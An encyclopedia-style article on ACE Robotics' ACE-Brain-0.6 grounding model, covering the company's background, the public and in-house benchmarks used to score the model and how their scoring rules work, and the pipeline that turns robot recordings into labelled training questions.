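# ACE-Brain-0.6: ACE Robotics' model for robot spatial perception

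## The release and the company behind it

ACE-Brain-0.6 is an artificial intelligence model that locates things in images for robots, a skill researchers call visual grounding. ACE Robotics, a company in Shanghai, released it on October 19, 2026. A user gives the model one or more images and a question in words. The model usually answers with a point or a box in the image, or a list of points if several objects fit the description. Some questions call for a count or a yes or no instead, and sometimes the right answer is "none" because the object is not there.

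*六项成绩超越GPT-6 Astra，上海独角兽发布9B具身模型* (周, 2026), written for a Chinese robotics newsletter, uses the example of picking up a cup to explain why a robot needs spatial perception. A robot told to "pick up the cup" must first find the cup in its camera image. If several similar cups are in view, it needs a further detail, such as colour or position, to tell them apart. Then it needs a spot on the cup where the gripper can take hold. The instruction contains none of this geometry. ACE-Brain-0.6 supplies it, and other software has to turn the grip point into an arm movement.

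The cup example covers two of the four abilities that 周 lists, identifying an object and finding where to touch it. The other two are counting the objects that meet a condition and locating an area by its relation to something else, such as the space to the left of a cup. According to ACE Robotics' launch text, published as 爱范儿's *六项评测超越GPT-6 Astra！大晓ACE-Brain-0.6以数据Scaling推动具身空间智能跃迁* (2026), a small position error may do no harm in a written answer, but it can spoil a robot's grasp and everything the robot was going to do next.

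### A model that points

ACE-Brain-0.6 is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, even when the answer is a location. According to the company's technical report, *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026) by Yinhe Wang, Tao Tao and colleagues, the model writes a point as two whole numbers between 0 and 1,000, one for each axis of the image, so the exact middle is (500, 500).

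ACE-Brain-0.6 has about nine billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts to improve its answers. ACE Robotics makes a selling point of this small size, and the launch text presents the model as a competitor to the best general-purpose ones. The company started with Qwen3.5-9B, from a series that Alibaba introduced in February 2026, and trained it further on questions with known answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B could already answer questions about pictures and was good at some kinds of grounding, so the extra training had to improve an existing skill more than create a new one.

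"Embodied model" is a looser term for any model that helps a robot perceive, plan or act in the physical world. One type, the vision-language-action model, or VLA, also takes images and an instruction, but it outputs the robot's movements. ACE Robotics released a VLA called ACE-Ego in June 2026 with the Multimedia Laboratory of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Gasgoo's *ACE ROBOTICS Teams Up With CUHK to Open-source New Model ACE-Ego* reported an average success rate of 72.8% on a benchmark of tabletop tasks for humanoid robots. That percentage measures completed tasks, whereas ACE-Brain-0.6's scores measure correct answers, such as marking the right part of a picture or counting objects accurately. The two kinds of score aren't comparable, even when the same company reports both.

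ACE Robotics' yardstick for the new model was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. ACE Robotics tried Astra as a controller for robot arms and saw that its skill at handling objects went together with strong grounding. The company then set out to match just that grounding ability in a small model.

### ACE Robotics

ACE Robotics is called 大晓机器人 in Chinese, and some English reports transliterate the name as Daxiao Robotics, as in Gasgoo's *Daxiao Robotics releases ACE-Brain-0.6, outperforming GPT-6 Astra in six benchmarks* (2026). According to *起底大晓* (丛, 2026), a strongly admiring profile, the Chinese name combines 大 from the name of Dacheng Tao, the chief scientist, and 晓 from that of Xiaogang Wang, the chairman.

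Gasgoo's *Ant Group Invests in ACE ROBOTICS* says the company was established in July 2025, citing the business-records service Qichacha. The interviewer in KrASIA's *Why world models alone will not solve robotics deployment problem* also gives that month as the founding date when speaking to Wang. The public first heard of the company at the end of that year. On December 4, its backer, SenseTime, published *ACE ROBOTICS to Open-Source Kairos 3.0 World Model* (2025), a statement announcing that Wang had been appointed chairman and that a product launch would follow two weeks later.

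SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that became known for computer vision, is tied to ACE Robotics through people, money and research. Wang co-founded SenseTime and remains an executive director there. *半年融资数亿美元，大晓机器人押注 “具身大脑”* (朝阳资本论, 2026) describes ACE Robotics as an independently run entity that came out of a SenseTime restructuring, while Gasgoo, drawing on public filings, calls it a new SenseTime unit. Two of the technical report's nine contributors and one of its five advisers work at SenseTime Research.

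Before ACE Robotics, Wang ran SenseTime's intelligent car business, whose team built a world model for driving in late 2024. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, such as what will happen to a glass if a hand pushes it. Tao, a Fellow of the Australian Academy of Science, was previously chief AI scientist at the robot maker UBTech and founding head of the retailer JD's research academy. According to 丛, both men studied under the computer scientist Tang Xiao'ou. The technical report lists Tao's affiliation as Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, not ACE Robotics.

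Investors put a lot of money into ACE Robotics in the first half of 2026, but the exact amount is uncertain. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, led an angel round in February; TechNode's *SenseTime-backed robotics startup ACE Robotics closes angel round led by Ant Group* (2026) reported the amount as undisclosed. Investors in a second round in June included the investment arm of the carmaker Geely, the chip company MetaX, and government-backed funds from Shanghai and Shenzhen. SenseTime's investment arm joined both rounds. For the first half of the year, 第一财经's *大晓机器人完成天使+轮融资 累计融资数亿美元* (2026) repeated the company's figure of "several hundred million" dollars. Four days earlier, 钛媒体's *大晓机器人完成天使+轮融资* (2026) had put the total at nearly $200 million. This lower figure is more precise, and the company's vaguer one gives no reason to assume a much higher total.

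The company's valuation is also unclear. The headline by 周 calls it a unicorn, meaning a private company worth at least a billion dollars, whereas 朝阳资本论 had put its value in the hundreds of millions that June. The value may have risen in between, but neither article cites a transaction that would establish it.

ACE Robotics develops models and a module, the A1, that are meant to give other makers' robots their intelligence. It does not build robot bodies itself. Before the ACE-Brain series drew attention, its best-known product was Kairos, an open-source world model that had reached version 3.1 by October 2026. The company also sells packages for hotel service, retail and inspection under the names Xiaoxin, Xiaoman and Xiaotu. 丛 cites unnamed insiders who mention its products being used for police patrols in Shanghai's Xuhui district, where the company is based, and for picking medicines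 in pharmacies. Those uses predate ACE-Brain-0.6, and the company has named no customer that runs the new model.

### How the series got to 0.6

The version number suggests a modest upgrade of ACE-Brain-0.5. What ACE Robotics did was closer to a change of direction.

The first model, ACE-Brain-0, dates from March 2026. In *ACE-Brain-0*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out to build a single model for cars, robots and drones. Their abstract describes three difficulties. Some situations are so rare that the training data hardly contain them, adjustments that help with one type of machine can undo those that help with another, and a model that learns a new domain may get worse at an old one. Gong and colleagues proposed spatial understanding as the shared foundation, reasoning that cars, robot arms and drones all have to work out where things are. The team's page on *ACE-Brain-0* lists spatial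 cognition, driving, low-altitude sensing and interaction with objects among the model's domains.

ACE-Brain-0.5 followed in July, in a thirty-author paper of the same name (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The team's model card, published under the name ACE-Brain, describes the change as a move from a model centred on understanding to a "closed-loop" model. In a closed loop, a system looks at the scene, plans, acts, and then checks how far the task has got before deciding what to do next. For instance, a robot clearing a table would have to notice that a plate had slipped from its gripper instead of carrying on to the next plate.

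Version 0.6 gives up most of that breadth. Its training questions are about finding, counting and relating things in images, with a small share of general image questions to preserve the model's other abilities. The two earlier models come in eight-billion-parameter versions. According to the technical report, 0.6 starts directly from Qwen3.5-9B rather than from the parameters of 0.5. The report treats ACE-Brain-0.5 as one of the new model's competitors.

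Some press coverage describes the model differently. 周 wrote that 0.6 includes the full loop of perception, planning, action and evaluation, and 王 (2026) wrote in *六项评测超越GPT6 Astra，大晓机器人发布具身新模型*, an article from the Xuhui district's official account, that it builds on its predecessor's loop. These descriptions may fit the company's research programme, but they are misleading about the model, since the technical report defines no task in which the model plans a job or monitors its progress. Those functions are in 0.5.

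The team does not say why it built ACE-Brain-0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B instead of ACE-Brain-0.5. One reason may be that the Qwen model, before any extra training, already did slightly better than ACE-Brain-0.5 on the public grounding tests. Training every version from the same Qwen model in the same way also let the team attribute differences between versions to the training data. The team had nine contributors, only three of whom had co-written the 0.5 paper.

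### Dates and access

The technical report is dated October 21, two days after the launch, and describes a slightly different version of the model from the one the company announced. The launch version was trained on about 1 million samples and the report version on about 1.54 million, and their scores differ a little. News articles from launch week, such as TechNode's *SenseTime co-founder’s ACE Robotics releases model for robot spatial perception* (2026), therefore give figures that do not match the report, although both sets are correct for the version they describe.

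On October 30 the company opened an API, which lets developers' programs send images and questions to the model while it runs on someone else's computers. 爱范儿's *比Astra更懂物理空间，ACE-Brain API来了* (2026) and 财经网's *大晓机器人正式推出ACE-Brain-0.6 API* (2026) both ran the company's announcement that day, in nearly identical words. Users get access by logging in to a website named ACE Hub. The announcement gives the training data and average score of the report version, so the API presumably runs that version. The company also promises faster answers than Astra's, but the text includes no timings. It gives no price either, so it is unclear whether developers pay. The team also plans a further release. According to the technical report, its training data will add questions in which every matching object is marked, and placement questions that take account of whether an object could be set down in the chosen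 spot.

An API makes a model easy to try, and the company recommends using it for that, naming robot handling, retail and the sorting of goods as areas to explore. An API is less obviously suited to running a working robot. When 丛 praised a smaller ACE Robotics model in June, 丛 argued that robots should not have to send their data to a distant server and wait, because a delay of a few hundred milliseconds is enough for a robot to smash a bowl. The same concern applies to any robot that relies on ACE Hub to locate objects.

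Developers could avoid the delay by running the model on their own hardware, but they would need its weights, the files that contain the trained parameters. For the two earlier models, ACE Robotics provides commands for downloading and starting them on the *ACE-Brain-0-8B* and *ACE-Brain-0.5-8B* pages of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It is unclear whether the company will release the weights for 0.6. The technical report refers to "an open 9B model", which suggests downloadable weights, but the phrase could equally describe Qwen3.5-9B, which is open regardless of what ACE Robotics does with its own version. The API announcement mentions neither a download nor a licence. Outsiders can use the API to repeat the public tests and check the company's scores, but without the weights and a licence to use them, they cannot adapt the model to their own robots or keep using a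 particular version after the company replaces it.

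## What visual grounding is and how it is tested

Visual grounding means finding the place or places in an image that a description in ordinary words refers to, or reporting that there are none. The description might name an object ("the blue mug"), single out one of several ("the mug nearest the sink"), pick out a part ("where to hold the mug") or describe a patch of empty surface ("the free space to the left of the mug").

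Other tasks in computer vision also locate things. Suppose a robot's camera shows three mugs on a kitchen counter. A traditional object detector works from a fixed list of classes that its developers chose before training. If "mug" is on the list, it draws a box around each mug, but it cannot use the words "nearest the sink", and it will miss a garlic press if that isn't on the list. Segmentation assigns pixels to objects, which gives the outline of each mug. 3D pose estimation gives a mug's position and orientation in space, for example 80 cm from the camera with the handle turned to the left. Action generation, the job of a VLA, gives the movements of the arm. Grounding takes a free-form description and gives a place in the 2D image, without distance, orientation or movement.

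These tasks overlap more than they used to. Newer detectors such as Grounding DINO accept object names as text, so they no longer depend on a fixed list. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) presents Rex-Omni, a single model that does both detection and pointing.

ACE Robotics uses "grounding" a little more broadly than the definition above. Its grounding tests include counting questions and yes-or-no questions about spatial relations, whose answers are not locations. A model that counts objects correctly has presumably located them, but a correct count alone doesn't prove that it did.

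### How models learned to point

Researchers were matching descriptions to objects in photographs well before today's VLMs. RefCOCO, a widely used family of datasets for this task, dates to 2014. But *PointArena* (2025) notes that these datasets cover only one use of pointing, finding an object. A robot also has to find places to put things down, and an empty patch of table has no outline for a detector to find.

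Yuan, Duan and colleagues (2024) worked on that problem in *RoboPoint*. They argued that language is too imprecise to guide a robot, since a plan to put a cup next to a plate doesn't specify the exact spot, so their model answers with points. To get training examples of empty space, they placed an object in a simulated scene, worked out its relation to the things around it, then deleted it and rendered the scene again. The surface where the object had stood became the correct answer to a question about free space. About 10,000 scenes yielded some 660,000 pairs of an image and a relation. Although the pointing examples were all synthetic, RoboPoint also worked on real photographs, where it was more accurate than GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

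Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) collected the pointing data for *Molmo and PixMo* from human annotators, who pointed at something in an image, described it, and then pointed at every other instance of it. Marking a point takes much less time than drawing a box or an outline, and the team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, gathered 2.3 million pairs of questions and points on 223,000 images. They also collected questions about things that were not in the image, so that a model could learn to say when something is absent. The resulting Molmo models can count by pointing to each instance in turn and then giving the total.

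Google DeepMind treated pointing as part of a broader skill it called embodied reasoning, which also includes judging trajectories and combining several camera views. *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) introduced a test of that skill with 400 multiple-choice questions. The company's specialised model, Gemini Robotics-ER, reached version 1.5 later that year. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists complex pointing among the model's main strengths and describes combining the model with a separate VLA. ACE Robotics divides the work similarly, using ACE-Brain-0.6 for perception.

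Pointing has since become a standard feature that developers compete on. In January 2026, *Molmo2* (2026) reported the best result so far on one of the main pointing tests and credited it partly to an early training stage devoted to pointing. In August, *PointRL* (2026) described a point as a compact interface between a model and other software. The same pair of coordinates can serve as a click on a screen, a target for a gripper, or a marker for the object a segmentation program should outline.

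### The answer format

*ACE-Brain-0.6* describes five forms the model's answers can take: a point, a list of points, a box given by two opposite corners, a whole number, or one of the words "yes", "no" and "none". Coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image, and the vertical axis starts at the top. A point at (250, 500) is therefore a quarter of the way across and halfway down any image. Molmo also used a fixed scale, from 0 to 100, but it numbered the points in a list, which ACE-Brain-0.6 does not do.

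The coordinate scale limits how precisely a model can point. In Yuan and colleagues' examples, RoboPoint writes coordinates as fractions with two decimals, such as 0.56. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, neighbouring values on that scale are almost 13 pixels apart. On ACE-Brain-0.6's scale the gap is 1.3 pixels, small enough to ignore for most objects a robot would pick up.

Robotics researchers have mostly settled on points rather than boxes. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *RoboRefer*. First, software can turn a point directly into a position in space if it knows the distance at that pixel. Second, when one object partly hides another, a point can mark the visible part of the hidden object, while a box around it often includes the object in front. Unlike a box, though, a point doesn't show how large the target looks.

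### From a point to a position in space

To move, a robot arm needs a target position in metres, not just a point in an image. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how software gets that position.

Asked about a cup in a camera image 1,280 pixels wide and 720 pixels high, ACE-Brain-0.6 answers with the point (640, 350). These coordinates are in thousandths of the image's width and height, so any program can convert them to pixels: 0.640 × 1280 ≈ 819 and 0.350 × 720 = 252, which puts the cup at pixel (819, 252).

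The pixel gives the cup's direction from the camera but not its distance. A small cup nearby and a large one farther away could fill the same part of the image. The robot therefore needs a depth camera, which measures how far away the surface at each pixel is. Suppose it measures 0.80 m at the cup along the camera's axis, the line that runs straight out from the lens.

The last two numbers come from calibration, the measurement of the camera's own geometry. Here the focal length is 900 pixels, and the axis passes through the image at pixel (640, 360). (That 640 counts pixels, so it marks a different place from the 640 in the model's answer.) The cup's distance from the axis is its offset in pixels, multiplied by the depth and divided by the focal length:

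- to the right: (819 − 640) × 0.80 / 900 ≈ 0.16 m
- upwards: (360 − 252) × 0.80 / 900 ≈ 0.10 m

The cup is therefore about 16 cm to the right of the camera's axis, 10 cm above it and 80 cm in front of the camera. The model supplied only the pair (640, 350). The depth came from a sensor, and the focal length and centre came from calibration. A second calibration has to establish where the camera sits relative to the arm. The robot also needs a gripper angle and a path that avoids obstacles, and the point provides neither. In the robot system described in *RoboAfford++* (Hao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a separate program works out the grasp after the model has pointed. Yuan and colleagues pass the 3D position to a motion planner.

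A small error in the image can become a large error in the real world, especially near the edge of an object. In their robot experiments for *RoboSpatial*, Song, Blukis and colleagues (2024) found that a shift of two pixels can become an error of 5 to 10 cm. In the example above, two pixels sideways are less than 2 mm, but if they take the point over the rim of the cup, the depth camera measures the wall behind it instead. If the wall is 10 cm farther back, the computed position is 10 cm too deep, and the gripper goes past the cup.

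### Referring to one object

ACE Robotics evaluates its model on seven public benchmarks and one of its own. It calls the unweighted average of the seven public scores Avg-7. Most of the public benchmarks check whether a point falls inside a mask, the exact set of pixels that count as correct. A point outside the mask is wrong, no matter how close it is.

Finding an object is easy when only one thing in view fits the description, but harder when the description has several parts that depend on each other. For example, one instruction from Zhou and colleagues is to place something between a pen holder and a keyboard, lined up with the logo on a cup. To answer, a model has to find all three objects, work out which side of the cup has the logo, and choose a spot that meets both conditions.

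Zhou and colleagues at Beihang University, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built RefSpatial-Bench for such cases, because the earlier robot tests they looked at needed at most two steps of reasoning. Items in RefSpatial-Bench need up to five steps, and more than 70% need more than one. The test has 100 location items, where the target is an object, and 100 placement items, where the target is free space. All use photographs of cluttered real scenes, and people annotated the masks. The score is the share of predicted points that fall inside the masks. *ACE-Brain-0.6* calls the test RefSpatial, which is also the name of the training dataset that Zhou and colleagues published with it.

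A further 77 items combine spatial relations in ways that do not occur in that training dataset. Zhou and colleagues could be read as counting them among the 200, whereas *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* describes them as additional. ACE Robotics appears to have tested its model on all 277 items, because the model's overall score of 71.84 corresponds to 199 correct answers out of 277, and most of the other scores it lists for this test also correspond to whole numbers out of 277. The extra items therefore make up more than a quarter of the RefSpatial score. They are a stricter test for models trained on the RefSpatial data than for other models, for which every combination could be new.

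PointArena covers a wider range of descriptions. Developed at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, it offers three ways to evaluate pointing: a fixed set of questions called Point-Bench, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and a robot arm that acts on a model's points. Point-Bench is the part that yields scores like those ACE Robotics lists under PointArena. It contains 982 image-question pairs in five categories of about equal size. Spatial questions are about position, such as the leftmost tree. Affordance questions are about useful parts, such as the handle for pouring. Counting questions require the model to point to every object of some kind. "Steerable" questions are about something relative to a point already marked in the image, such as the item closest to it. Reasoning questions require an inference, such as which man-made object in view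 is tallest.

After an annotator wrote a question for Point-Bench, three anonymous models tried to answer it, and the question was kept only if at most one of them succeeded. The test therefore consists of questions that models in spring 2025 tended to get wrong, and a model that scores low on it would not necessarily fail as often on everyday requests. The images came from public sources and were posted after April 20, 2025, so they were not in the training data of models that existed then, but a model from 2026 could have been trained on them.

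An answer is correct only if it has as many points as there are targets and every target has a point on it. For questions outside the counting category, models were asked to give one point, and only the first was scored if they gave more.

### Counting and marking every instance

A robot asked to clear all the bottles off a table has to find every one. One example in *ACE-Brain-0.6* shows fifteen bottles. Keeping track is hard because bottles overlap, a row of identical ones gives no landmarks, and the model has to stop once it has found them all.

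PixMo-Count, from Deitke and colleagues, tests whether a model counts the objects in an image correctly. They wanted a harder test than CountBenchQA, an existing counting test with known limitations. They ran an ordinary object detector over images from the web and, for each image, chose the type of object with the most confident detections. People then checked 120 images for each count from 2 to 10. The team split these 1,080 images evenly, leaving 540 in the test set. The scores in ACE Robotics' comparison fit 529 images better than 540 (its model's 86.96% is 460 out of 529), perhaps because some of the web images are no longer online. The difference of eleven images is too small to matter much.

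Because the test checks only the total, a model that overlooks one chair and counts another twice still gets full marks. The counting questions in Point-Bench prevent this by requiring a separate point for each object. But they give no partial credit, so correctly marking nine of the ten blue cars on a street scores zero. This understates how useful a partly right answer is, since a robot clearing a table might do well enough with nine bottles out of ten, especially if it can look again afterwards.

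The range of PixMo-Count is narrow too. Every test image has at least two of the objects to be counted, so the test does not measure whether a model would report objects that are not there. It also does not measure how a model handles twenty or thirty items, a common number on a shop shelf.

### Relations and free space

The meaning of a spatial phrase depends on the frame of reference. "In front of the car" usually means near the bonnet, wherever the viewer stands, but a plain box has no front, so "in front of the box" more likely means between the box and the viewer. Song and colleagues, at Ohio State University and NVIDIA, distinguish three frames of reference: the camera's, the object's own, and the surrounding room's. In one of their robot tasks, the arm had to put something in front of a toy pony, meaning on the side its head was facing.

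Their test for this is RoboSpatial-Home, 350 questions that people wrote about real indoor scenes, photographed with an iPhone that has a depth sensor. The questions do not state the frame of reference, so a model has to infer the one that the questioner had in mind. There are three types:

- *Configuration* questions are about a relation between two objects, such as whether a mug is to the left of a laptop. The answer is yes or no.
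- *Compatibility* questions are about whether an object would fit in a place, such as a chair in front of a table. The answer is again yes or no.
- *Context* questions are about where there is room, such as a spot on the table for a plate. The answer is a point.

The score for yes-or-no questions is the percentage of correct answers. For questions answered with a point, Song and colleagues describe the scoring rule for RoboSpatial-Val, a larger test they generated automatically. They take a set of valid points from the geometry of the scene and count an answer as correct if it falls inside the convex hull of that set, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the points. They call this rule arguably too strict, because a sensible answer just outside the hull counts as wrong.

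RoboSpatial scores can mislead because much of the test is yes-or-no. The percentages that Song and colleagues and ACE Robotics report are consistent with 123 configuration, 105 compatibility and 122 context questions. If that split is right, a model that guessed on the first two types and failed every context question would still score about 33%. The same guessing would score zero on a test made up only of pointing questions. The overall RoboSpatial score is also a poor measure of whether a model can find a free spot, since only about a third of the questions test this.

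Where2Place covers only free spots. Yuan and colleagues created it alongside RoboPoint because they knew of no dataset for identifying free space. It has 100 photographs from homes and offices. One group of people wrote an instruction for each image, describing an empty region by its relation to other things, and a different group drew the mask from the instruction. This split was meant to reduce bias, because someone who had written "left of the bowl and on the tarp" would know which spot they meant even if the words were ambiguous. Thirty of the images use types of relation that were absent from RoboPoint's synthetic training data.

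The score is the percentage of the model's points that fall inside the mask. *iFlyBot-VLM Technical Report* (2025) calculates this percentage for each image, then averages over the images. A model does not have to cover the region or give more than one point, so it can gain by giving fewer, safer points. A single point in the middle of the free area scores 100%, while five points with one outside it score 80%.

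The rule also ignores what the robot is holding. A point in a 5 cm gap between two bowls can be correct because the gap is free space in the image, but a dinner plate will not fit there. The compatibility questions in RoboSpatial address this problem, but only with yes-or-no answers. To generate such questions for training, Song and colleagues used 3D data and required at least 10 cm of clearance around the object. Neither test has a model choose a spot for an object of a particular size and then check whether the object would stay there.

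### Affordances

An affordance is what an object or one of its parts lets an agent do. A drawer handle can be pulled, and a knife handle can be held. A question about an affordance is harder when it describes a use without naming the part. If asked where to hold a knife to cut bread, a model has to infer from how knives are used that the answer is the handle, and then locate that narrow strip of pixels.

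Hao and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from the carmaker Xiaomi EV and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a test called RoboAfford-Eval, which ACE Robotics lists as RoboAfford. Of its 338 questions, 114 have a whole object as the target, identified by features such as its colour or position, 124 have a functional part, such as the handle of a teapot, and 100 have free space. People outlined the correct areas as polygons. Each question's score is the share of the model's points that fall inside the outline, and the overall score is the average across questions. Points outside the image count against the model.

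Hao and colleagues took those 100 free-space questions from Where2Place and changed only the format of the coordinates. Their other 238 questions also use Where2Place images. The free-space questions therefore count twice in Avg-7, once as the whole of Where2Place and once as 30% of RoboAfford. Together they determine 18.5% of the average, so a model that does well on them gets more credit than the label "seven benchmarks" suggests.

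ShareRobot's images are closer to what a robot sees. Ji, Tan and colleagues built the dataset in *RoboBrain* (2025) from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings. It also covers planning and gripper paths, but ACE Robotics uses only the affordance part. For this part, Ji and colleagues labelled 6,522 images and set aside 522 of them for testing. They define an affordance as the area where a human hand makes contact with the object, and mark it with a box. This is a natural definition for a cup or a drawer, but it is less suitable for a gripper with two flat fingers, which might get a better hold somewhere a person would not touch.

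It is less clear how ACE-Brain-0.6 is scored on ShareRobot than on the other six tests. ShareRobot's reference areas are boxes, but *ACE-Brain-0.6* describes all answers on the public tests as points, counts or yes-or-no words. Most plausibly, a point is correct if it lies inside the contact box. If so, a box a few dozen pixels wide leaves little room for error, which would help explain why models score much lower on ShareRobot than on RoboAfford.

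The seven tests also differ greatly in size but have equal weight in Avg-7. One question in Where2Place moves the average by 0.14 points, about ten times as much as one question in Point-Bench.

### RobotGrounding

None of the tests so far covers all the questions that ACE Robotics considers important for a robot, so the company wrote its own. RobotGrounding has 2,591 questions about images from robot recordings. People drew a box by hand around each relevant object and checked the result for each question. The team kept the recordings behind these images out of the training data. But the questions follow the same categories as the model's training questions, which gives ACE-Brain-0.6 a bigger advantage than it has on the public tests.

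Many of the questions are about finding a single object, described by its name, an attribute, its place in a row, its relation to something else or its role in the task. Others involve placement locations, counting, marking every instance, or yes-or-no spatial judgements. About 21% of the targets take up less than 1% of the image, which is the area of a 96 × 96 pixel square in a 1280 × 720 picture. About 15% of the questions use an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, where objects can appear quite different than they do from across the table.

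The public tests largely lack two kinds of question. In the first, the correct answer is "none" because the named object is absent or no object has the named attribute, as when someone asks for a red cup and all the cups are white. A robot that always points at something would pick up the wrong cup. The scoring counts any reply to these questions as correct if it contains no point. A model that answered "none" to everything would still gain little, because the team included an equal number of questions about things that are present.

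In the other kind, a red box marks an object in one image, and the model has to find the same object in an image that another camera took at the same moment. The question does not name the object, so the model has to recognise it from its appearance and surroundings. A robot might use this skill to choose an object in the wide view of a fixed camera and then find it again in the close-up from its wrist camera.

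The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores for 14 groups of questions, so each group counts for about 7%, however many questions it contains. This keeps the many questions about single objects from dominating the result, but a group with few questions can then affect it as much as one with hundreds.

Two of the 14 groups use boxes as answers and differ only in how closely the model's box must match the reference. Both measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the model draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 square pixels and cover 7,200 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. The model's box passes in the group with a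 threshold of 0.5 but fails in the one with a threshold of 0.75, where it could be at most 14 pixels too far to the right.

Most of the other groups use points, and their test is less strict than those that use masks. A point is correct if it lies inside the hand-drawn box or on its edge. If the model gives several points for a single target, all of them must meet this condition. If the task is to find every instance, the model must give exactly one point for each, in a different box.

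This makes little difference for a book or a carton, because the object nearly fills its box. *ACE-Brain-0.6* acknowledges that the rule is lenient for thin or hollow objects, and the effect can be large. For example, if a spoon 20 cm long and 2 cm wide lies diagonally on a table seen from above, the smallest upright box around it is a square with sides of about 15.6 cm. Treated as a plain strip, the spoon covers 40 of the box's 242 square centimetres, so roughly five-sixths of the area that counts as correct is bare table. For a roll of tape standing on its side, the centre of the box is in the hole. A model that pointed there would be marked correct, even though a gripper sent to the same spot might close on nothing.

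## How robot recordings become training questions

A robot recording typically contains camera images, the arm's movements and a short instruction, such as "put the red mug in the sink". A model can learn from it which movements tend to follow which images. But the recording rarely includes the mug's location, the position of its handle or the number of other mugs on the counter. According to the launch text from 爱范儿, there are plenty of records of what robots did, but a model trained on them may not understand why a particular object was the target or where the action should take place.

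ACE Robotics used other AI models to add the missing labels to the recordings, though people could do this by hand, as Deitke and colleagues' annotators did for PixMo. The company then used fixed rules to turn the labels into questions and answers.

### The sources

The robot recordings come from more than thirty families of related datasets. They show the kind of scene the finished model must handle, with a gripper in view, objects crowded together and sometimes a view from a camera on the robot's wrist. But they are repetitive, since a laboratory may film the same table hundreds of times.

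First-person video of people handling objects adds more variety. It also shows where hands touch the objects, which helps with questions about where to hold a pan or how to open a jar.

The remaining sources are general pointing data and 3D data. Some of these images have labels for parts of objects as well as whole objects, and the pipeline uses the verb in a question to choose the right part, such as the handle for a question about opening a drawer. 3D data can clarify spatial relations that are ambiguous in a flat image, such as which of two boxes is farther from the camera. Sources like these already have labels, so the team only had to convert them to the model's question format, whereas the robot recordings had to be labeled first.

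It is unclear whether all of this material is public. The launch text lists "private Ego data" (egocentric, or first-person, data) among the sources. 周 also mentions it, as does 母 (2026) in *9B具身模型六项评测超过GPT-6 Astra，大晓机器人发布新基模*. The technical report, *ACE-Brain-0.6*, describes using open datasets. Its conclusion refers to "open robot, egocentric, object-centric, and spatial data", where "open" could describe all four kinds or just the robot data. The company may also have changed the data mix between the launch and report versions.

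ACE Robotics does record people at home. *ACE-Data-0* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company developed with Nanyang Technological University to film household activity, both at a table and across a whole room. But Cao and colleagues release the dataset, so "private" would be an odd word for it, and the technical report does not cite it. If some of the training data is private, outsiders cannot rebuild the full training set, even with a perfect copy of the pipeline.

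### Labelling a frame

For example, a one-minute recording to be labelled might show a robot arm picking up a red mug from a kitchen counter. The counter also holds two white mugs, a steel kettle, a folded cloth and a chopping board.

At 30 frames per second, the recording has 1,800 images, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours. The pipeline keeps the frames in which the gripper opens or closes, or the arm makes a large movement. These keyframes tend to show the moments that matter for the task. In the example, the pipeline keeps the frame where the gripper closes on the red mug, although the gripper hides part of the mug at that moment.

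Next, a VLM lists the objects visible in the keyframe: a red mug, white mugs, a kettle, a sponge and a chopping board. It has mislabelled the cloth as a sponge. The list becomes the image's vocabulary, the set of names that later steps use. The technical report takes this approach from *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (Pätzold, Nogga and Behnke, 2025), which used a VLM to describe the visible objects and a detector to find their bounding boxes from those descriptions. Using two models makes sense because a VLM can name almost anything, while a detector is built to locate things.

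The detector here is Grounding DINO. As Liu, Zeng and colleagues explain in *Grounding DINO* (2023), it compares the features of the image with those of the text, selects the 900 places in the image that best match the words, and refines them into boxes. Each box it returns comes with the phrase it matches. Giving the detector a list of names is sensible because it works better with plain names than with longer descriptions. On RefCOCO, the older test of matching descriptions to objects, Liu and colleagues' smaller model found the right object only about half the time before they trained it on data of that type, and 89% of the time afterward.

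In the kitchen frame, Grounding DINO draws boxes for each name but makes two mistakes. The box around the red mug includes one of the gripper's fingers, and "white mug" gets three boxes instead of two because the kettle reflects one of the mugs.

The pipeline then refines the boxes with SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta. The model outlines every object in an image that matches a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", or an example that a user marks with a box (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). Because an outline follows the object's edge, the smallest box around it is usually tighter than the detector's original box. The box around the red mug now leaves out the gripper's finger.

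Given a phrase such as "teapot", one part of SAM 3 uses the whole image to estimate the probability that the image contains a match. Other parts score how well each candidate region matches the phrase, assuming the image does contain a match. Each region's final score is the product of the two. If a region scores 0.8 but the probability that the image contains a teapot is only 0.1, the final score is 0.08 and SAM 3 rejects the region.

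A separate SAM 3 branch corrects the names. It can change "sponge" to "cloth", but it cannot move a box or add a new one. This prevents a naming error from making a correct location wrong, but it also means that any object the detector missed stays missing.

Finally, a VLM checks whether each box matches its name. It can only remove boxes. In the example, it removes the reflection, leaving one red mug, two white mugs, the kettle, the cloth and the chopping board, all with correct names and close-fitting boxes.

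### Rules for the questions

ACE Robotics calls its training data "verifiable", meaning that each answer has to follow from a label or other evidence attached to the image. A program can then check the answer against that evidence, so no person has to judge whether it is accurate.

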